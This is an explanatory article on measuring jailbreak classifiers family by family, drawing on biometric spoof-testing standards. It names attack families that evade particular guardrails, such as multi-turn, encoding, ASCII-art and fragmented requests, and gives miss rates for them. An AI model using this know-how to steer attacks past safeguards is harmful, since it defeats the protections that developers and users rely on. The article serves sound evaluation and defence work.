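# Reporting how well jailbreak classifiers perform on each attack family

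## What a single block rate leaves out

A misuse classifier is a model that reads conversations between a person and an AI system and flags attempts to get prohibited help, such as instructions for making weapons or malicious software. Developers of large language models run these classifiers, also known as guardrails or safeguard classifiers, in front of the main model or beside it. To test a classifier, developers collect people's attempts to get past it and count how many it stops, and they often publish the result as one percentage. Reporting by attack family instead gives a separate figure for each technique in the test, as testers of fingerprint and face readers already do for each type of fake.

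### Classifiers, jailbreaks and attack families

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey that also tested nine guardrails, defines the classifier's job as choosing whether to allow or block. The classifier may look at the prompt, the reply, or the main model's internal state while that model is generating the reply. If the classifier blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. Some classifiers read both sides of the conversation together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in January 2026 why it had moved to that design. A reply about "food flavorings" looks innocent without the request, which uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents.

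A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards; Anthropic used roughly that definition in July 2026, in a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. An attack family is a set of jailbreaks that share a technique and differ in the harmful request they carry. Three examples:

- role play, where the request arrives as part of a story or a character's lines;
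- encoding, where the request is in a cipher or an odd notation;
- multi-turn attacks, where the conversation starts harmlessly and reaches the request several messages later.

Testing a classifier requires both attacks and harmless inputs. The block rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

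Most classifiers compute a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a request is blocked. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives. OpenAI described a similar tradeoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models but can get in the way of benign users. A block rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a classifier that blocks everything scores 100%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by setting their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then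 testing it on attacks. The threshold and the resulting false positive rate make up the classifier's operating point.

A classifier's block rate also doesn't measure how often attacks produce harmful answers, because the main model may still refuse a prompt the classifier misses. Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, in front of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali and every attack from one multi-turn family. Llama gave a fully harmful answer to the Bengali prompts 4.4% of the time and to the multi-turn attacks 91% of the time.

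### Two detectors and ten kinds of fake

The introduction to the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), gives an example of two spoofing detectors. A tester presents ten kinds of fake to each detector, every kind equally often. The standard calls each kind a "presentation attack instrument species", meaning fakes that are made by the same method but copy different people's characteristics. This is the biometric counterpart of an attack family.

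| | Each of kinds 1 to 9 | Kind 10 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 stops | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| System 2 stops | 85% | 85% | 85% |

System 1 scores five points higher overall than the other system. But ISO/IEC rate it worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who learns of the tenth kind of attack can then defeat the device every time.

If the ten kinds are ten families of jailbreak, an attacker who knows nothing about either classifier needs roughly the same number of attempts to get a first success against each. Trying the families in random order, the attacker reaches the one that System 1 doesn't block after 5.5 attempts on average. Each attempt against System 2 has a 15% chance of success, so the first success takes 6.7 attempts on average.

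After that the two systems differ. Suppose the attacker wants answers to eight prohibited questions, the number Cunningham and colleagues set their testers. With System 1, the other seven questions take one attempt each, for a total of about 12 or 13 attempts, and the classifier blocks four or five of them. With System 2, the attacker starts over on each question and needs about 53 attempts, and the classifier blocks about 45 of them. Each block also gives the developer evidence to act on, for instance by closing an account. The System 2 estimate assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which favors the classifier because a real attacker would notice which variants got through and reuse them.

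The attacker's method against System 1 is what Cunningham and colleagues call a "universal jailbreak", a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a domain. An attack family with a block rate of zero gets past the classifier, but it is a universal jailbreak only if the main model also answers most of those questions.

System 2's advantage is that no single discovery defeats it completely, but it is still not strong, because an attacker can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. At 15% per try, ten independent tries are enough for an 80% chance.

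ISO/IEC also describe when the ranking reverses. If something prevents attackers from using the tenth kind of attack, System 1 stops everything they have left, while every remaining kind still works some of the time against System 2. Developers can sometimes rule out a kind of attack through product design. For example, multi-turn attacks are impossible in a product that accepts one message and returns one reply, so it doesn't matter there if the classifier can't detect them. In an open-ended chat product, that weakness could be the most important fact about the classifier.

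### The tester sets the weights

The total in the table is a weighted average. For a test with k families, write w for a family's share of the attempts and b for the block rate on that family:

aggregate block rate = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

The b's belong to the classifier at its operating point. The w's come from whoever assembled the test. In the standard's example each w is one tenth, and System 1 gets 9 × 0.1 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Other shares for the tenth family give other totals:

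| Tenth family's share of the test | 1% | 10% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, aggregate block rate | 99% | 90% | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| System 2, aggregate block rate | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

System 1 is the same classifier in every column, and only the mix of attacks changes. A tester who includes ten examples of the tenth family among a thousand attempts will report a 99% block rate, even though the classifier is no better at blocking that family. An attacker who knows about the tenth family sends only those attacks, as in the last column. An aggregate block rate always lies between the rates for the best and worst families, but an informed attacker gets the worst family's rate, so some testers also report that family's miss rate.

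In real tests, the weight each attack family gets in the block rate often depends on how the attacks happened to be collected. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the attacks from a red-teaming challenge, an event at which participants tried to jailbreak a model, into seven families. The family of impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 696 of the dialogues, or 51.0%, because participants liked to try those attacks. That family would therefore get more than half the weight in any single block rate calculated on the collection. A different family had the highest success rate, at 17.2%.

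Wang and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts for each of their nine attack methods. Prompt Guard missed none of the attacks from two methods and between 94% and 100% from five others. Its average miss rate, with each method counted equally, was 59.7%. Counting each prompt equally lowers this to 49.7%, because Prompt Guard caught all of the largest set, 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. If that set had contained 10,000 prompts, all caught, and the other results had stayed the same, the miss rate would have been about 11%, and the developer could truthfully have advertised a block rate of 89%. Prompt Guard ranks first on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard, which averages miss rate with attack success, delay, memory use and false positives, though they warn of gaps in its detection.

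The mix of attacks can also affect which of two classifiers looks better. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) contains results for Llama Guard, another classifier from Meta, and GradSafe, a detector that uses the main model's gradients. On attacks that add a machine-optimised string to the request, Llama Guard missed 3% and GradSafe 77%. On attacks that a genetic search had written in readable prose, Llama Guard missed 21% and GradSafe 4%. In a test made of these two families alone, GradSafe would miss fewer attempts overall if the machine-optimised strings made up less than about 19% of them. Both classifiers missed at least 98.5% of the sessions in a multi-turn family, which readers could not infer from Llama Guard's average miss rate of 38.7%.

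*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a real filter that closely matches System 1. The filter flags text that a language model considers improbable, and its threshold was set to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. Given 100 harmful requests in several forms, it blocked all 100 when they carried a machine-generated string and none when a search had wrapped them in fluent sentences. On a test with nine prompts of the first form for each one of the second, it would block 90%.

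Their guard model, a much larger classifier that judges meaning, was more like System 2 but with higher block rates, blocking 96% to 98% in every form. Its results were this even only for the attacks in the comparison. With the fluent attack, 3% of attempts got a harmful answer past the guard model. That rose to 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a family in which an attacking model rewrites its own prompts, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

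Anthropic's first generation of jailbreak classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its test from 86% to 4.4%, which the company summarised as blocking 95% of attacks. Further testing found that the classifiers remained vulnerable to two broad categories of attack: those that split a request into scattered pieces and those that get the model to disguise its reply. The 95% figure was correct for the attacks tested, but a customer or regulator could not have learned from it that either category existed.

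### Where a total is the right figure

Some questions are about totals, such as how much compute a system uses. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which one classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a second that needs more compute. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and from that they could work out that the first stage accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. An estimate like this should weight each attack family by its actual share of traffic, and it has to change when the traffic does. It doesn't need separate figures for each family, because a flagged exchange takes the same compute to check whichever family it belongs to.

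The false positive rate on ordinary traffic is also an average. Anthropic reported that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of use. Ordinary users aren't searching for the inputs the classifier handles worst, so the average is a fair measure of how often they are wrongly refused as a group, though chemists or security engineers may well be refused more often than other people.

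A total can also track one classifier across versions, provided that the test stays fixed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a measured rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In an example published by Chouldechova and colleagues, one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply.

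If the attacks, their shares of the test and the scoring all stay the same, a clear fall in the total block rate probably means that something in the classifier has got worse. A rise is harder to interpret. Suppose an update turns System 2 into System 1. The block rate on the standard's ten-family test rises from 85% to 90%, but attacks from the tenth family, most of which the old version blocked, now get through every time.

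## How biometric standards report spoofing-detection errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets rules for testing presentation attack detection (PAD), the biometric field's term for telling a genuine face, finger, iris or voice from a fake. The example with ten kinds of fake comes from this standard, which covers only attacks at the sensor, such as a mask in front of a camera. The Czech national edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), includes the metrics clauses in English.

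### Species and error rates

A species is a group of fakes made with the same recipe but copied from different people. ISO/IEC also define a narrower group, the series, such as ten silicone copies of one person's fingerprint. Copying several people shows whether a recipe works generally, but it also adds variation between people's features.

Species can be very narrow. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity-checking products, counts photographs printed on two different printer models as two species in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A photograph with eyeholes cut in it is another species.

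If the tester can see the detector's decisions, the error rate on attacks is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. Under the standard, testers compute it for one species at a time:

APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Res_N) / N

N is the number of attempts with that species. Res is 1 for an attempt that the detector classifies as an attack and 0 for one that it classifies as genuine. If a detector catches 141 of 150 attempts with gelatine fingers, its APCER for gelatine is 1 − 141/150, or 6%.

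The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, is the share of genuine attempts that the detector classifies as attacks. Testers must report both rates. They must also report how many decisions on fakes were right and wrong, in total and by species, series, test subject and source (the person whose features the fake copies).

Sometimes a sensor doesn't react at all. Testers report how often this happens as a non-response rate, separately for each species and for genuine users. They have to define a non-response (the standard's example is no image within five seconds) and say when it counts towards the error rate. A non-response to a fake can be a good result for the designer, since any reaction may give the attacker a clue about how the detector works.

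ISO/IEC define one summary across species, the APCER at a given attack potential. Attack potential is ISO/IEC's measure of what an attacker brings in knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. For a chosen level AP:

APCER at AP = the highest APCER among tested species with attack potential AP or lower

Suppose a face system accepts 1% of printed photographs and 4% of paper masks, both of which take little skill to make, and 30% of silicone masks, which take a lot. Its APCER is 4% at the low level and 30% at the high level. As with the worst-family miss rate, the standard uses the maximum mainly because an informed attacker will choose the attack that works most often among those they can carry out. Attackers who choose at random, or who know less than the laboratory, would succeed less often.

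ISO/IEC also argue that the maximum is more reliable because attackers can use fakes that nobody tested. That is true, but the maximum is still not an upper limit, because an untested fake could do better than every tested one. Testers may omit this summary from their report, but they must include the APCER for each species.

### When the whole system is under test

A fake that gets past the detector usually still has to match the person it imitates. Testers therefore measure the whole system with the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attempts with each species that the system accepts. The IAPAR can be much lower than the APCER if the matching step stops fakes that the detector missed.

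IAPAR depends heavily on the matching threshold. In the standard's example, a strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% but rejects 65% of genuine users, while a looser one gives an IAPAR of 41% and rejects 1% of them. ISO/IEC require testers to add the two rates so that a vendor can't look secure by rejecting nearly everyone. The sum is 65% for the strict threshold and 42% for the looser one.

The required sum is hard to reconcile with a rule a few pages earlier, under which any report that combines APCER and BPCER into one figure does not conform to the standard. The same objection applies to the sum, because a total of 42% could mean that the system accepts 41% of fakes or that it turns away 41% of customers. For a detector on its own, ISO/IEC permit a different single figure, the BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20, for example, is the BPCER when the APCER is one in twenty, or 5%.

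### Why ISO/IEC rate species separately

Ordinary biometric tests measure how often a system confuses one person with another. Testers can recruit people who resemble the eventual users, and ISO/IEC expect the error rates to stay about the same if testers add more people or switch to a different group. Testers can't sample fakes this way. Any material that can hold a ridge pattern might fool a fingerprint reader, and its age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio affect the outcome. ISO/IEC think a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake from current materials, and that the error rates would still not carry over to new ones.

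The number of attempts needed for testing also grows in proportion to the number of species. ISO/IEC estimated that a proper statistical analysis of the fingerprint example would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. FIDO requires 150 attempts per species, so testing 10,000 species would take 1.5 million. Nobody runs that many, so every published result is based on a small set of species that someone selected.

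Results also depend on the tester, since someone with more practice may find a better angle, pressure or mixture and get a higher error rate with the same recipe. ISO/IEC therefore treat an APCER above zero as proof only that the fake can succeed. They warn that rates may not be comparable between similar tests or reproducible by another laboratory. Even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

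These objections apply to any precise error rate, including the rate for a single species, but they are more damaging to a total. If a second laboratory gets 12% on gelatine where the first got 6%, an engineer can compare the two recipes. If the laboratories report different totals, the cause could be the recipes, the testers' skill or the choice of species, and the engineer can't tell which from the totals alone.

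The standard also describes a security evaluation that does not rely on averages. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, an evaluator first checks that the detector performs acceptably on a standard set of fakes. The evaluator then tries to defeat it, within the attack potential chosen for that evaluation. As a basic rule, the product fails if the evaluator can build even one "golden fake" that gets through repeatedly, whatever its score in the first stage.

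Finding such an attack doesn't require a large sample. ISO/IEC suggest testing broadly first, then retesting the fakes that got through. In the strictest version, a fake counts as successful if it gets through once in the first phase and at least once more in the second. If a fake does worse in the second phase, the evaluator should still try to improve how it is made or presented.

### What certifiers require

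The standard sets no pass mark, so certification programmes set their own. The two below both use 150 attempts per species. The figures for iBeta, a US test laboratory, come from its *PAD Testing* (2022) and cover its tests of the detector without the matching step.

| Programme | Species | Total attempts | Share of fakes the product may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO biometric component, lower levels | 14 | 2,100 | 15% of each species |
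| FIDO biometric component, higher levels | 14 | 2,100 | 7% of each species |
| FIDO face verification | 14 | 2,100 | 7% of each species and 4% overall |
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | 900 | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | 750 | 1% |

For a FIDO test, the laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one fake of each person for each of the 14 species, for a total of 210 fakes. It presents each fake ten times. Six of the species are simple, such as printed photographs, and the other eight take more skill or better source material. The vendor sets the operating point, which stays fixed throughout the test. The limits apply to IAPAR because the system under test includes the matching step.

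An early draft of the FIDO rules, from January 2018, set a 20% limit but allowed one species at each of the two difficulty levels to exceed it, as long as no species reached 50%. The 2025 rules have no such exception.

FIDO's face verification programme limits how many fakes a product can accept, both for each species and overall. The limit for each species is 7%, which allows ten acceptances in 150 attempts. The overall limit allows 84 acceptances in 2,100 attempts, or 4%. A product that accepted ten fakes of every species would meet the limit for each species but fail overall, at 6.7%. If the overall limit were the only one, all 84 acceptances could come from one species, and a product could pass while accepting 56% of paper masks, for example.

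A buyer may not see any of this detail. FIDO requires the laboratory to document the IAPAR for each species and to report the most successful one, but only the vendor may share the report. For login components, the public record shows the level achieved and the limit for that level. This guarantees that no tested species exceeded the limit, which a total wouldn't guarantee, but it doesn't identify the most successful species.

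iBeta's Level 1 avoids the pooling problem by allowing no successes at all. Borgstrom (2025), in *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter*, reported for iBeta that a face detector from the company Iris ID had an APCER of 0% over 900 attacks. A total of zero means zero for every species. The letter leaves the BPCER to the final report, however, so a reader of the letter alone can't tell how many genuine users the detector turns away.

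The distinction also matters at Level 2, where the 1% limit allows seven successful attacks in 750 attempts if iBeta applies it to the total. All seven could come from a single species, which would have an APCER of 4.7%.

### The standard has no Level 1, 2 or 3

Vendors often advertise that a product has passed "ISO 30107-3 Level 2". *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a page by the security vendor VU Security, calls the belief that the standard defines such levels the industry's most repeated mistake. Even iBeta's comparison of the two programmes opens by saying that the standard "establishes two main levels" of testing. iBeta later explains that ISO standards set no limit for certification and that neither the laboratory nor its clients may claim that ISO has certified a product.

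In the standard, "level" can refer to how much of the system is under test, the attacker's potential, or the depth of a Common Criteria evaluation, none of which is a grade that a product passes.

iBeta's levels have a different origin. In Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, a 2021 interview, iBeta's Gail Audette explained that the company had based them on the letter levels A, B and C proposed by the researcher Stephanie Schuckers. An auditor from NIST, the US standards agency, had told iBeta that offering a Level 3 was its own business decision. iBeta decided against it at the time, partly because of the cost to clients and partly because it doubted that it could repeat such a test fairly from one vendor to the next.

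iBeta introduced a Level 3 for face systems in June 2025, with custom-made hyper-realistic masks and more time for the tester to plan each attempt, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post. A company that fails may retry twice in the preparatory phase and once in the test itself, so a pass could follow several failures. The identity company Yoti was the first to pass, as reported in Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

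BixeLab, another laboratory that runs Level 3 tests, warned in early 2026 that people compare and summarise the results without regard to the conditions that produced them, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. The standard doesn't define Level 3, so two laboratories can use the name for different tests. To compare two passes, a buyer needs to know the laboratory, the species and the number of attempts.

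### How the breakdown gets lost

Product announcements often combine the results for different attack species into a single rate. Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO face verification program, certifies Aware* (2025) reports a spoof accept rate of 1.05% for the company Aware across more than 1,000 attacks, including morphs, deepfakes and masks. The announcement's summary doesn't specify which of these attacks were accepted.

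In this case, the FIDO limits allow a partial reconstruction of the per-species results. If the figure comes from the usual 2,100 attempts, 1.05% is 22 acceptances. The 7% limit allows each species at most ten, so at least three species must have got through. Without the certificate, the same 1.05% could come from a single species getting through in 22 of 150 attempts, or about 15% of the time.

Researchers often lose more information by averaging the attack error with the error on genuine users. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris) – The 2020 Edition* (Das, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reports an average error of 29.78% for the winning entry in a competition for detectors of fake irises. The winner wrongly rejected 0.46% of genuine irises and accepted 59.10% of the fakes. A detector that got 29.78% of each wrong would have the same average, but it would turn away too many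 genuine users to be usable at a door, while the winner would be usable but insecure.

The 59.10% is itself a weighted average over five kinds of fake, so a reader has to undo two steps in the headline number to find out which fakes worked. Das and colleagues published the two component rates, which makes the first step easy to reverse.

### Known and unknown attacks

A detector may do well on a species because its developers trained it on that species. ISO/IEC caution more generally in the standard that results give no information about attacks outside the test. But no clause requires testers to separate species the developer had seen from species that were new to it. The closest provisions are in the part on Common Criteria, where evaluators start from a list of typical attacks and are expected to devise more of their own.

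For certification, FIDO tells laboratories to give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing", so a vendor can train on every species it will face. This makes the test fair and repeatable, and FIDO wants laboratories to use roughly equivalent species, but a pass is then evidence about known attacks. Audette said in her 2021 interview that vendors will design systems to beat the specific attacks on a certifier's list, and that attackers will learn to use others. iBeta chooses the species itself, which limits such preparation but doesn't show how a detector performs on new attacks.

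The practice of separating known from unknown attacks comes from competitions and research. An early example is LivDet's fingerprint competition. *LivDet 2017* (Mura, Orrù and colleagues, 2018) describes a round in which entrants received training images of fakes made from wood glue, Ecoflex (a silicone rubber) and Body Double (a moulding silicone), and were tested on fakes made from gelatine, latex and liquid Ecoflex. None of the test materials was in the training set, but liquid Ecoflex is clearly more similar to the training materials than gelatine is, so how new an "unknown" species is depends on how the organisers define a species.

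ASVspoof, a series of challenges on detecting synthetic and altered speech, does the same with the software that generates the voices. Its fifth edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024), used eight attacks for training, eight different ones for development and another sixteen for the final evaluation. Entrants could adjust their systems on the development attacks without learning anything directly about the last sixteen.

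The results used the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a detector misses attacks and rejects genuine speech equally often. The best entry that used only the official training data had an equal error rate of 8.61%. In the part of the challenge that allowed outside data and pre-trained models, the best was 2.59%. Part of this large gap could come from outside data that resembled the test attacks, so the 2.59% is weaker evidence about performance on new attacks. Both numbers also pool all sixteen attacks. Keeping attacks unknown is a separate precaution from reporting the error for each one, and a test can include only one of these precautions.

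In *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019) collected videos of 13 types of face spoof. They trained a detector on 12 types, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every type. The equal error rate averaged 16.1%. It was 2.1% for printed photographs, 26.5% for transparent masks, and 50.2%, about the same as guessing, for make-up that disguises the wearer.

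The detector in that experiment handles some new attacks very well and one not at all, so the average misleadingly suggests moderate performance across them. Even the separate figures are somewhat optimistic, because an equal error rate uses the threshold that balances the two errors on the test data, and a developer who has never seen an attack can't choose a threshold that way. The same issue arises for jailbreak classifiers, where researchers also withhold whole attack families from training.

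### Biometric terms and their jailbreak counterparts

The biometric terms translate fairly directly to jailbreaks if the person a spoof imitates corresponds to the harmful request in a jailbreak. Several of the counterparts below are approximate.

| Biometric term | Jailbreak counterpart |
|---|---|
| Presentation attack instrument (one fake) | One jailbreak prompt or conversation |
| Source (the person copied) | The harmful request inside the jailbreak |
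| Species | Attack family |
| Series | Several jailbreaks that apply one technique to the same request |
| Bona fide presentation | Harmless input |
| APCER | Miss rate for one family |
| APCER at a given attack potential | Worst-family miss rate among families within an attacker's means |
| BPCER | False positive rate |
| Non-response rate | Share of inputs on which the classifier returns no verdict |
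| IAPAR | Share of attempts from one family that get a harmful answer out of the whole system |
| False reject rate of the full system | Share of harmless requests that the classifier or the main model refuses |
| Golden fake | A jailbreak that works repeatedly, though not necessarily on other requests |
| Species absent from the training data | Held-out family, or novel family if it appeared after the classifier was built |

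The biggest difference is how easily an attack can be repeated. A gelatine finger takes materials and practice and eventually wears out, whereas a prompt takes almost no effort to copy and works just as well for the hundredth person who pastes it. This affects how to judge an attacker's skill. A European project called BEAT scored the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out. FIDO adapted BEAT's scheme but dropped this distinction for simplicity, which is reasonable for masks, since a second attacker still has to make or buy one. With jailbreaks, an expert might need weeks to discover a technique that anyone can then use in seconds, so a rating based on discovery alone would badly understate the risk after the technique is published.

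Attackers can also combine techniques. A single request can be in code, inside a story, and spread over several messages. FIDO would call each such variation of a physical attack a new species, but doing the same for prompts would quickly create too many categories. Ten techniques that can be mixed freely give 1,023 combinations, counting each technique alone. Testers therefore have to decide which combinations to treat as separate families.

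An attacker who is refused can also easily change a few words and try again, or have another model do it. FIDO requires face verification systems to stop a user after five transactions. A chat service can limit suspicious accounts too, but ordinary users send many messages and a determined attacker may have several accounts. A low miss rate per attempt therefore protects a chat service less than an equally low APCER protects a door that strictly limits attempts.

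Testing is much easier for prompts, however. ISO/IEC explain that automated testing is often not an option for biometrics, because detectors may rely on extra sensors whose signals are impractical to store and replay. When a classifier takes only text as input, a tester can send exactly the same prompts to two classifiers, or to one classifier before and after an update. Testing all 1,023 combinations with 150 attempts each would take 153,450 prompts, which a computer could manage but a laboratory that makes fakes by hand could not.

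However, automation doesn't remove the tester's influence. Testing with a saved set of prompts shows how a classifier handles those prompts, but real attackers change theirs when the classifier blocks them. Someone still has to write new attacks or build a program that does, and a more skilled tester or a better program will find more misses.

Testers of jailbreak classifiers also have a labelling problem that biometric laboratories mostly avoid. A laboratory knows which fingers are gelatine because it made them. Whether a request seeks prohibited help is often a matter of judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree about a question on pesticide chemistry, for example. The classifier's measured miss rate and false positive rate can then depend on whose labels the tester uses.

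## Sorting attacks into families

To report a miss rate for each family, testers have to decide which attacks belong together. Even testers who group by technique have to decide how broad each technique should be. For example, they could count hiding a request in code as one technique, or count each code separately. Some testers don't group by technique. The choice of grouping affects which failures a reader can see.

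### Five rules for grouping attacks

Grouping attacks by technique matches how attackers work, since someone who finds a cipher that gets past a classifier can encode almost any request with it. A tester can put two jailbreaks in the same family if a person who has one could make the other without discovering anything new. Deciding this takes effort and judgement, and two people may disagree about what makes a prompt work.

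Grouping attacks by source dataset is easier because the labels already exist, but it can hide an attack family that a classifier mostly misses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 19 systems as jailbreak detectors on four datasets. Some were dedicated detectors, and others were general-purpose language models asked whether a prompt was harmful. One general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, missed between 1% and 16% of the attacks in each dataset, but it missed 88% of requests drawn as ASCII art (letters built out of keyboard characters), which made up about a ninth of one dataset.

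A dataset's name can also suggest the wrong attack family. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) takes its prompts from a multi-turn benchmark but uses only the last message of each conversation. Labeling these prompts with the benchmark's name would make them look like multi-turn attacks.

Some testers group attacks by the kind of tool that wrote them. Wang and colleagues put attacks written with the help of a language model in a "generation-based" family. Prompt Guard missed none of the attempts from one tool in this family and 94% of those from another. The first tool alters human-written templates, so its output probably resembles the shared jailbreak prompts that Prompt Guard also catches every time.

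A classifier may also recognise the writing style of the tool that generated a prompt instead of the attack. In an early run, Waibl and colleagues found that a small model from Mistral caught about 97% of plainly worded harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After they had a different model paraphrase those requests, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

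Sorting attacks by harm domain, the subject of the request, shows which topics a classifier misses. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of plainly worded requests about hacking but only 67% of those about self-harm. These figures can't show which ways of disguising a request work.

The last option is to let an algorithm cluster prompts that have similar internal representations in the classifier. This could reveal a technique that nobody has named yet. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes a project that found styles of evasion by clustering 5,700 real jailbreaks. But clusters taken from a classifier's representations are specific to one version of that classifier, so a developer can't use them to compare two products or check an update. Attacks that the classifier can't distinguish from ordinary conversation may also be grouped with harmless prompts, and a tester most needs to find those attacks.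 Clusters are therefore better for suggesting new families than for defining the ones in a report.

### Crossing technique with harm domain

Every jailbreak has a technique and a subject. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate dimensions and applies each attack to requests from all eleven of its harm domains. Some lists of attack families mix the two, with entries such as "role play", "malware" and "encoding". An encoded request for malware fits both "malware" and "encoding", so the miss rates for those entries depend on where it is filed.

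A grid with techniques as rows and harm domains as columns avoids this. It can also show failures that a breakdown by technique or by domain alone does not. Suppose a test has ten techniques and ten domains, with equally many attempts in each of the 100 cells, and the classifier misses every encoded request about chemistry but catches everything else. Its miss rate is 1% overall, 10% for encoding and 10% for chemistry, but 100% in the cell for encoded chemistry requests.

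Technique and subject seem to interact. Maple and colleagues found that eight open-weight models rarely gave unsafe answers to plain requests about indiscriminate weapons. Under attack, that subject had one of the two largest increases in unsafe answers. A tester who checked only plain requests would have thought it one of the safer subjects.

The fairest way to fill the grid is to apply every technique to the same requests, as Waibl and colleagues did with 620 harmful ones. If a classifier then does worse on one row than another, the choice of requests can't be the reason.

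### How published taxonomies divide attacks

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into five families: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. *HE-Guardrail* adopted the same division in 2026. Implicit attacks disguise the request, for instance by translating it into a language in which the model has had little safety training. The first three families are defined by how an attacker produces the prompt, the fourth by what the prompt looks like, and the fifth by how many messages the attack takes. An attack in which a language model writes and optimises a whole conversation could therefore fit three of the five, and Wang and colleagues class theirs as multi-turn.

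Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 attacks into six families according to whether the attack changes the prompt and, if so, how the attacker produces the new one:

- human-written prompts from the internet;
- obfuscation, such as codes and translation;
- heuristic search, which usually starts from human-written prompts;
- feedback-based methods, which revise a prompt according to how the model responds;
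- attacks written by a language model that the attacker has trained for the purpose;
- changes to the target model's generation settings, with no change to the prompt.

The last family matters little for a classifier that reads only prompts, because the prompt is just the plain request. The other families gave very different results with and without defences. One heuristic attack succeeded 87% of the time on average across nine models, but its success rate fell to zero with Prompt Guard. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts that such methods produce. Two feedback-based methods, which produce more varied and natural prompts, still succeeded more than 15% of the time against eight defences at once. A developer who ranked the families by their success against unprotected models would therefore have prioritised the wrong one.

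The two taxonomies also group the same attacks differently. Wang and colleagues put machine-optimised strings and genetic search together because both optimise a prompt. Chu and colleagues put genetic search under heuristics. They group machine-optimised strings with attacks in which a model rewrites its own prompts, because both use feedback. Either choice is defensible, but a reader can't compare a figure for "optimisation-based" attacks with one for "feedback-based" attacks.

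The BELLS benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) sorts attacks into only three families, crossed with 11 harm domains. Syntactic attacks change the characters, narrative attacks wrap the request in a story or template, and generative attacks come from a model that keeps refining them. General-purpose models did worst on the generative family, while specialised detectors often failed completely on the syntactic one. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, caught about 80% of the jailbreak prompts overall. (The paper's summary table lists this figure under direct requests, but the breakdown by harm domain shows that two headings are swapped.) The team's blog post of the same title reports that LLM Guard caught none of the requests in two simple encodings.

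BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, also has three families, but different ones. Waibl and colleagues dropped the generative family because its prompts depend on the model the attacker used to find them. The worst family in BELLS may therefore have no counterpart in BELLS-O.

| Taxonomy | Families | Finer units | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | 9 attacks tested | Separate family |
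| Chu and colleagues | 6 | 17 attacks tested | None tested |
| Mariaccia and colleagues (BELLS) | 3 | Several techniques in two families, one in the generative family | Excluded |
| Waibl and colleagues (BELLS-O) | 3 | 13 techniques | Excluded |
| Maple and colleagues | 4 | 8 categories, 17 mechanisms | Excluded |

*Guarding the Guardrails* partly addresses this lack of agreement. It cross-references its seven families to earlier classifications, so readers can translate at least some results between them.

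### Evidence from inside the models

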